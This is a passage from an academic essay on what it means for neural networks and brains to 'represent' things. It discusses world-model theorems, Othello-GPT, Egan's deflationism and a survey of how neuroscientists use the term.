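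*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state, provided the failure rate is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. In the proof, the agent needs knowledge only for its first choice, after which wandering at random is as good as any other behavior. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

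Both theorems also assume that someone can give the agent any goal and see how its choices change. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes this assumption. Its agents can rely only on their own history, so any knowledge of the world must be in their memory. The question is then again about internal states, and researchers can test whether the agent uses them.

### Text that feeds on itself

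When a language model reads a person's text, each new token comes from outside, whatever the model predicted. When the model writes, it samples a token from its own predictions and takes that token as its next input. This resembles a Kalman filter with a gain of zero, because nothing from outside corrects the loop. Even so, it is not obvious that the model is running off-line in the sense that matters for representation.

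The orbit network is easier to judge. It can also take its own output as input, and it produces long, accurate orbits this way. Its states keep matching a simulated planet that has no influence on them, which is a form of decoupling. But the network takes no commands and, like the clock in a sealed room, continues a process without comparing possible actions, so it would fail Grush's test.

Each token in a chatbot's reply is an action as well as a prediction. This differs from imagery in Grush's account, in which the brain withholds the command from the muscles. Private reasoning before an answer is closer to off-line use. Suppose a model playing chess writes out what would follow from each of three moves and then picks one. The written positions serve as the second chessboard if they affect the choice. A researcher could test this by altering one of the predicted positions and checking whether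 the model picks a different move.

Baltieri and colleagues' distinction also applies to dialogue. A model that continues a dialogue by writing both sides may have learned only how such dialogues usually go. To choose between replies, it would need to predict how the other person would react to each, including replies the model would not normally give.

A model can also prepare for later text without writing anything down. In a 2025 study of circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations contained features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", which does not rhyme, it wrote a line that led up to that word.

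This is good evidence of use, and the word the state concerns is absent, since the model has not written it yet. However, the state seems to work more like a goal than a prediction. If the line ended in some other word, we would say that the model had failed to carry out its plan, not that the plan had been false. The experiment supports planning ahead in the ordinary sense, but it does not show that the model used an internal simulator to imagine a line for each rhyme and compare them.

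Of the four systems in the table, the Doom agent has the strongest claim to a representation that meets all five criteria, largely because its designers connected the simulator to the controller and could test it against the real game.

| Criterion | Doom agent | Pole-balancing agent with hidden observations | Shortest-route taxi model | Orbit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information | Yes, though it loses details such as the number of monsters | Yes, mainly about swinging the pole up | Yes: a probe finds the current intersection 91% of the time | Yes about positions; doubtful about forces |
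| Used by the system | Yes: the controller learns from the simulator's predictions | Yes: the controller acts on the internal network's output | Untested: nobody changed the states that the probe reads | Untested by intervention |
| Can be wrong | Yes: it predicts that fireballs will vanish | Yes: its pole settles at a tilt | Unclear: it gives wrong turns after detours, but no experiment traced them to a state | Unclear: its force predictions are wrong, but it learned them only in later training |
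| Matches structure | Partly: enough to teach dodging at the right temperature | Partly: only where the task requires it | Poorly: it treats one place differently after different routes | Orbits match; the implied laws of force do not |
| Runs without feedback | Yes, for whole games during training | Yes, between real observations | Writes whole routes, but there is no evidence that it compares them first | Continues orbits, but takes no commands |

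## Whether representation is a fact about the system or a way of describing it

People who agree that the Doom agent's simulator meets all five criteria may still disagree about what this reveals. Realists, such as Shea and Gładziejewski, would say that the simulator's states represent the game because of their role in the agent, and that this would be true even if nobody had studied them. Deflationists accept that the states exist and that the agent computes with them, but regard "this state stands for a fireball" as a description researchers add because it is useful. Pluralists doubt that there is a single question to answer, because different research projects need different concepts of representation.

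### One network in two machines

Many animals find their way home by path integration, which means adding up their movements to track where they are. A small network could do this for a robot in a corridor. Every second, the network receives the robot's velocity and adds it to a running total. After velocities of 2, 3 and −1 metres per second, the total is 4 and the robot is 4 metres from its charger. To get home, the robot drives back until the total is zero. If its wheels slipped on the way out and it is actually only 3 metres from the charger, it will overshoot by 1 metre.

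An engineer then copies the network into the controller of a water tank, where its input is the flow through a pipe in litres per second. After the same three inputs, the total is again 4, and the tank holds 4 litres more than it should. The controller opens a drain until the total is zero. If the tank has lost 1 litre through a leak that the flow meter missed, the controller will drain 1 litre too many.

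The weights and the arithmetic are the same in both machines, but for a realist the content has changed from a distance to a volume. On Shea's theory, it changed because the network has a new task function. The engineer installed it to keep the water level steady, and we can explain how the controller succeeds and why it sometimes fails only if the total stands for a volume. If the network had ended up in the tank by accident, Shea would presumably treat it like Swampman and say it had no settled content about water at first. Gładziejewski's conditions do not mention history, so a realist who relied on them could say the content changed immediately. Either way, the change does not depend on how anyone describes the network.

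A pluralist would ask which claim is at issue. On the three levels Baker and colleagues distinguish, the total now carries information about a volume, its format is as easy to read as before, and a different device uses it. An engineer comparing algorithms can reasonably call the representation the same, while one looking for the leak can reasonably call it different.

### Egan's mathematical content

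The philosopher Frances Egan, the best-known deflationist, distinguishes two kinds of content in *How to think about mental content* (2014). One is mathematical content, which comes from the function a mechanism computes. The mechanism's inputs represent the function's arguments, and its outputs represent the function's values. In one theory of reaching, for example, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's position to find the movement it needs. A sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure, given the distance and bearing of both the ship and the treasure from home port. The mathematical description mentions neither arms nor ships, so it is true of the mechanism in any environment. The network represents numbers and their sum in both the corridor and the tank.

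Egan calls "four metres from the charger" cognitive content. Theorists assign it to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain, and Egan considers it a gloss on the theory, not part of it. The robot's total corresponds to turns of the wheels as well as to metres of corridor, and Egan doubts that any natural relation, such as causation or evolutionary function, singles out one of these as the content. The choice depends on what the theorist wants to explain. For Egan, moving the network to the tank changed both its surroundings and the ability to be explained, so a different gloss became useful.

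Egan makes the same point with an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua. On Earth, its states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an exact duplicate vary with shadows, which also helps its owner see. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows, but readers on Earth would find this much less helpful than "edges".

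To justify the gloss, a theorist must show that the device uses the state in a way that serves the ability in question. The gloss also allows for error, though only relative to a task. When the wheels slip, the network still adds its inputs correctly, but it misrepresents the robot's position relative to the task of getting home. If a faulty unit made the total 5 instead of 4, the mathematical content would be wrong too. Egan writes in *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that mental states have accuracy conditions "only relative to a pragmatically motivated gloss".

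### Is the mathematics any more real?

Egan's position depends on a contrast between mathematical content, which is essential to the mechanism, and cognitive content, which is not. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, objects that it may be indeterminate which function a system computes, and that Egan has yet to explain how to settle such cases. The running total illustrates this. If a voltage of *n* stands for the number *n*, the network adds 2, 3 and −1 to get 4. If a voltage of *n* stands for 2 to the power *n*, the same voltages represent the multiplication 4 × 8 × ½ = 16. Nothing in the circuit determines which reading is correct. If the choice has to depend on the theorist's purposes, then mathematical content, like cognitive content, looks like a gloss.

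Other critics think that neuroscientists need worldly content for more than presentation. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies argue that Egan's realism about vehicles is hard to reconcile with her pragmatism about content, because researchers rely on content to identify the vehicles. In AI, for example, nobody could have picked out the relevant directions among *Othello-GPT*'s activations without first guessing that they concerned the board. Egan can reply that a guess about content may help researchers find a mechanism without being part of the finished account of how it works. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, a 2025 paper, argues that some areas of the field do use content as part of the theory, and proposes three principles for identifying them.

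Egan's theory seems able to explain errors in image recognition without saying that the network misrepresented anything, though such errors might seem to require it. A tiny change to the pixels of a cat picture can make a network label it a dog, even though the network computes the same function as always. Because the theory includes facts about the environment as well as the mathematics, it can state that the function's output usually goes with cats but did not for this picture. It is harder to say whether the word "misrepresented" adds anything to that explanation.

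Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, questions what would follow even if Egan were right about science. If scientific explanations may refer only to causal processes, we should expect them to leave out representation, and its absence is no reason to think it less real. Egan's arguments therefore support conclusions about what computational theories need better than they support conclusions about what exists.

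### Asking the researchers

Both sides appeal to scientific practice, so it matters what scientists mean by "representation". In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) used a survey to investigate this without asking for definitions. They sent 14,338 emails and advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. They analysed the answers of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers who passed an attention check and met the other conditions.

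Participants read about an invented brain study in which people saw pictures of faces and houses while researchers recorded activity in the fusiform face area. They then rated six descriptions of that activity from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Two were causal: the activity "responds to" or "processes" the stimulus. One was that it "carries information" about it. The other three were that it "represents", "is about" or "identifies" the stimulus. Favela and Machery varied the story to see what made a difference:

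| What varied | Effect on agreement with "represents" |
|---|---|
| Whether a single neuron or a whole area responded | No detectable effect |
| Whether the area responded only to faces, or to houses too | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; no clear effect for neuroscientists |
| Whether the activity just correlated with faces, or the area was also part of a wider network | No detectable effect |

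Participants readily accepted the causal and informational descriptions, but for "represents" the average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". Answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposing camps. Yet the overwhelming majority said that cognition involves representations.

In another story, the face area responded once to a house. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would call this a misrepresentation, but neuroscientists and psychologists tended to disagree that the brain had made an error. Philosophers were less reluctant to say that it had.

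Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is unclear because researchers do not know what makes something a representation. They also suggested that researchers confuse representations with natural signs, such as smoke, which indicates fire but cannot misrepresent it. Their article proposed either reforming or eliminating the concept, without favoring either option. Favela and Machery's *Precis* (2024) argues that both are unlikely to succeed, since scientists pay little attention to philosophers' definitions and use the word too widely to give it up. It adds the option of accepting the imprecision, which may help people in different fields talk to each other, as the imprecision of "gene" seems to have done.

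The middling answers may show caution rather than confusion. The stories described a correlation and, in one version, a connection to a wider network, but no intervention. Someone with a clear concept of representation, which required that the system use the state, could reasonably have declined to commit. Favela and Machery acknowledge a similar problem with the story about the house: scientists may want to know more about what a brain area does before they call its response a mistake. The nearly unanimous "yes" is also hard to interpret. In a comment on the *Precis*, Inman Harvey pointed out that some people use representations to explain cognition, while others regard them as something to be explained, and both would say yes.

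### Reform it, drop it or leave it alone

In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Baker is a "hopeful reformer" who would reserve the word "representation" for cases where evidence about evolution, development or learning supports more than a causal description. He suggests a further experiment that compares how scientists describe activity in a small, species-specific process and in a large, evolutionarily old one. If they call only the second a representation, biological function matters to them after all.

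Inês Hipólito, in *Representation crisis* (2024), took the results as a reason to move away from computational theories of the brain. In her view, people develop mental representations through culture. Favela and Machery, in *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, wondered how radical her proposal was, since it kept the concept of representation.

The neuroscientist John Krakauer objects to tolerating any imprecision in the term "representation". In a discussion that Middlebrooks (2025) published as *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*, he argued that mental representations are undoubtedly real, since diseases such as Alzheimer's selectively destroy people's capacity for them. He wants neuroscientists to stop using the same word for neurons that merely carry information, because it creates the impression that they have begun to explain that capacity. The philosopher Rosa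 Cao shared his worry but would let each field keep its own usage, as long as nobody shifts between usages.

Egan suggested in the same discussion that neuroscientists mean something causal or informational, and say "represents" to link their findings to abilities such as seeing or grasping. Machery replied that the survey counts against this, because participants should have accepted "represents" and "responds to" equally if the two meant the same thing. That is a fair objection to a claim about the word's meaning, but Egan's main claim is about its purpose, which the survey did not test.

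### What representation talk is for

Richmond (2023), in a *Commentary* on the survey, makes that question central. Favela and Machery assume that the concept of representation is meant to sort brain activity into representations and everything else. But researchers who model traffic as a fluid are borrowing equations that work, not claiming that traffic is a fluid. A survey asking whether they agree that "the traffic is a fluid" would miss the point.

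Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* develops this into an account of neuroscience. Calling a state a representation of something lets researchers use the structure of the environment as a model of the brain. Suppose a mouse takes a winding path and then runs straight home. The path out and the shortest way back are geometrically related, and the mouse's behaviour follows that relation. Researchers can therefore look for processes in its brain that would compute the relation, and describe them in terms of distances and directions. The strategy succeeds only if the resulting model of the brain's causal processes is accurate.

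This can settle some disputes about content. Activity that seems to encode which way an animal is about to turn may instead track where the animal is, if animals drift to one side before they turn. Richmond would say the activity represents location, because location gives the better model. Likewise, volume gives the better model of the network in the tank.

Richmond does not offer this as a definition of representation, and thinks philosophers can explain how such descriptions work without one. Ecologists can truthfully explain a fall in fish numbers by a loss of trees, even though biologists have no strict definition of "fish" or "tree". Richmond also does not deny that the brain states are real or that explanations using them can be true.

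Cao's account is closer to a set of conditions. A researcher needs a probe that can pick out the same state repeatedly, and changing that state must have the effects expected from its supposed role. What counts as the right role depends on the context and on what the researcher wants to explain. Richmond sympathises, but thinks that listing conditions for being a representation invites the old objection that deflationism is either realism with a new definition or a denial that representations exist. Cao's version has the advantage that neural network researchers can use it to decide which experiments to run.

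### Can two teams both be right?

Favela and Machery did not survey AI researchers as a group, which they count as a limitation. The term "representation" is at least as ambiguous in AI. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) separates a functional sense, in which an activation pattern is a representation because of its effects, from a relational sense, in which a scientific model represents its target. In the relational sense, a network that predicts floods represents a river, but Duede sees no general reason to think that its individual units and weights stand for parts of the river. So one team could say that the network represents the river, another could say that its hidden layers do not, and both could be right. Duede's doubt is about deep learning in general, and Othello-GPT, which has directions in its activations for individual board squares, appears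 to be an exception.

Two teams can also describe the same network differently and both be right, because they have different aims. A team that wants to control an Othello network's present behaviour might say that it represents the board, because edits to its internal board state change its moves. A team that wants to know what the network can learn next might say that it represents only part of the board, because it often gets the whole board wrong when trained to output it.

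Two claims about a state can't be reconciled by saying they serve different purposes if they predict different results. Suppose one team says that later layers use a state as "black" and another says that they use it as "mine". They could test this by copying the state for a black disc when Black is about to move and pasting it into the same square when White is about to move. If the layers use it as "black", the network's moves should suit a black disc there. If they use it as "mine", the moves should suit a white one. The edits by Nanda and colleagues favour "mine", whichever description either team prefers.

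Realists, deflationists and pluralists can all accept this kind of evidence. They would predict that adding 1 to the running total makes the robot overshoot by a metre and the controller drain an extra litre. They can also test how much information a state carries, and whether the readout and the effects of an edit generalize to new inputs. Even the historical part of Shea's theory is partly testable, since researchers can compare saved copies of a network to see which stage of training preserved a state. But these experiments cannot show whether that history determines the state's content or only helps a theorist choose a description.

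Readers may take a claim about representation to mean something the team did not test. "The model represents that it is being tested" could mean that a probe can detect this from the model's activations, or that the detected state changes how the model behaves, so the team should say which experiment it ran.
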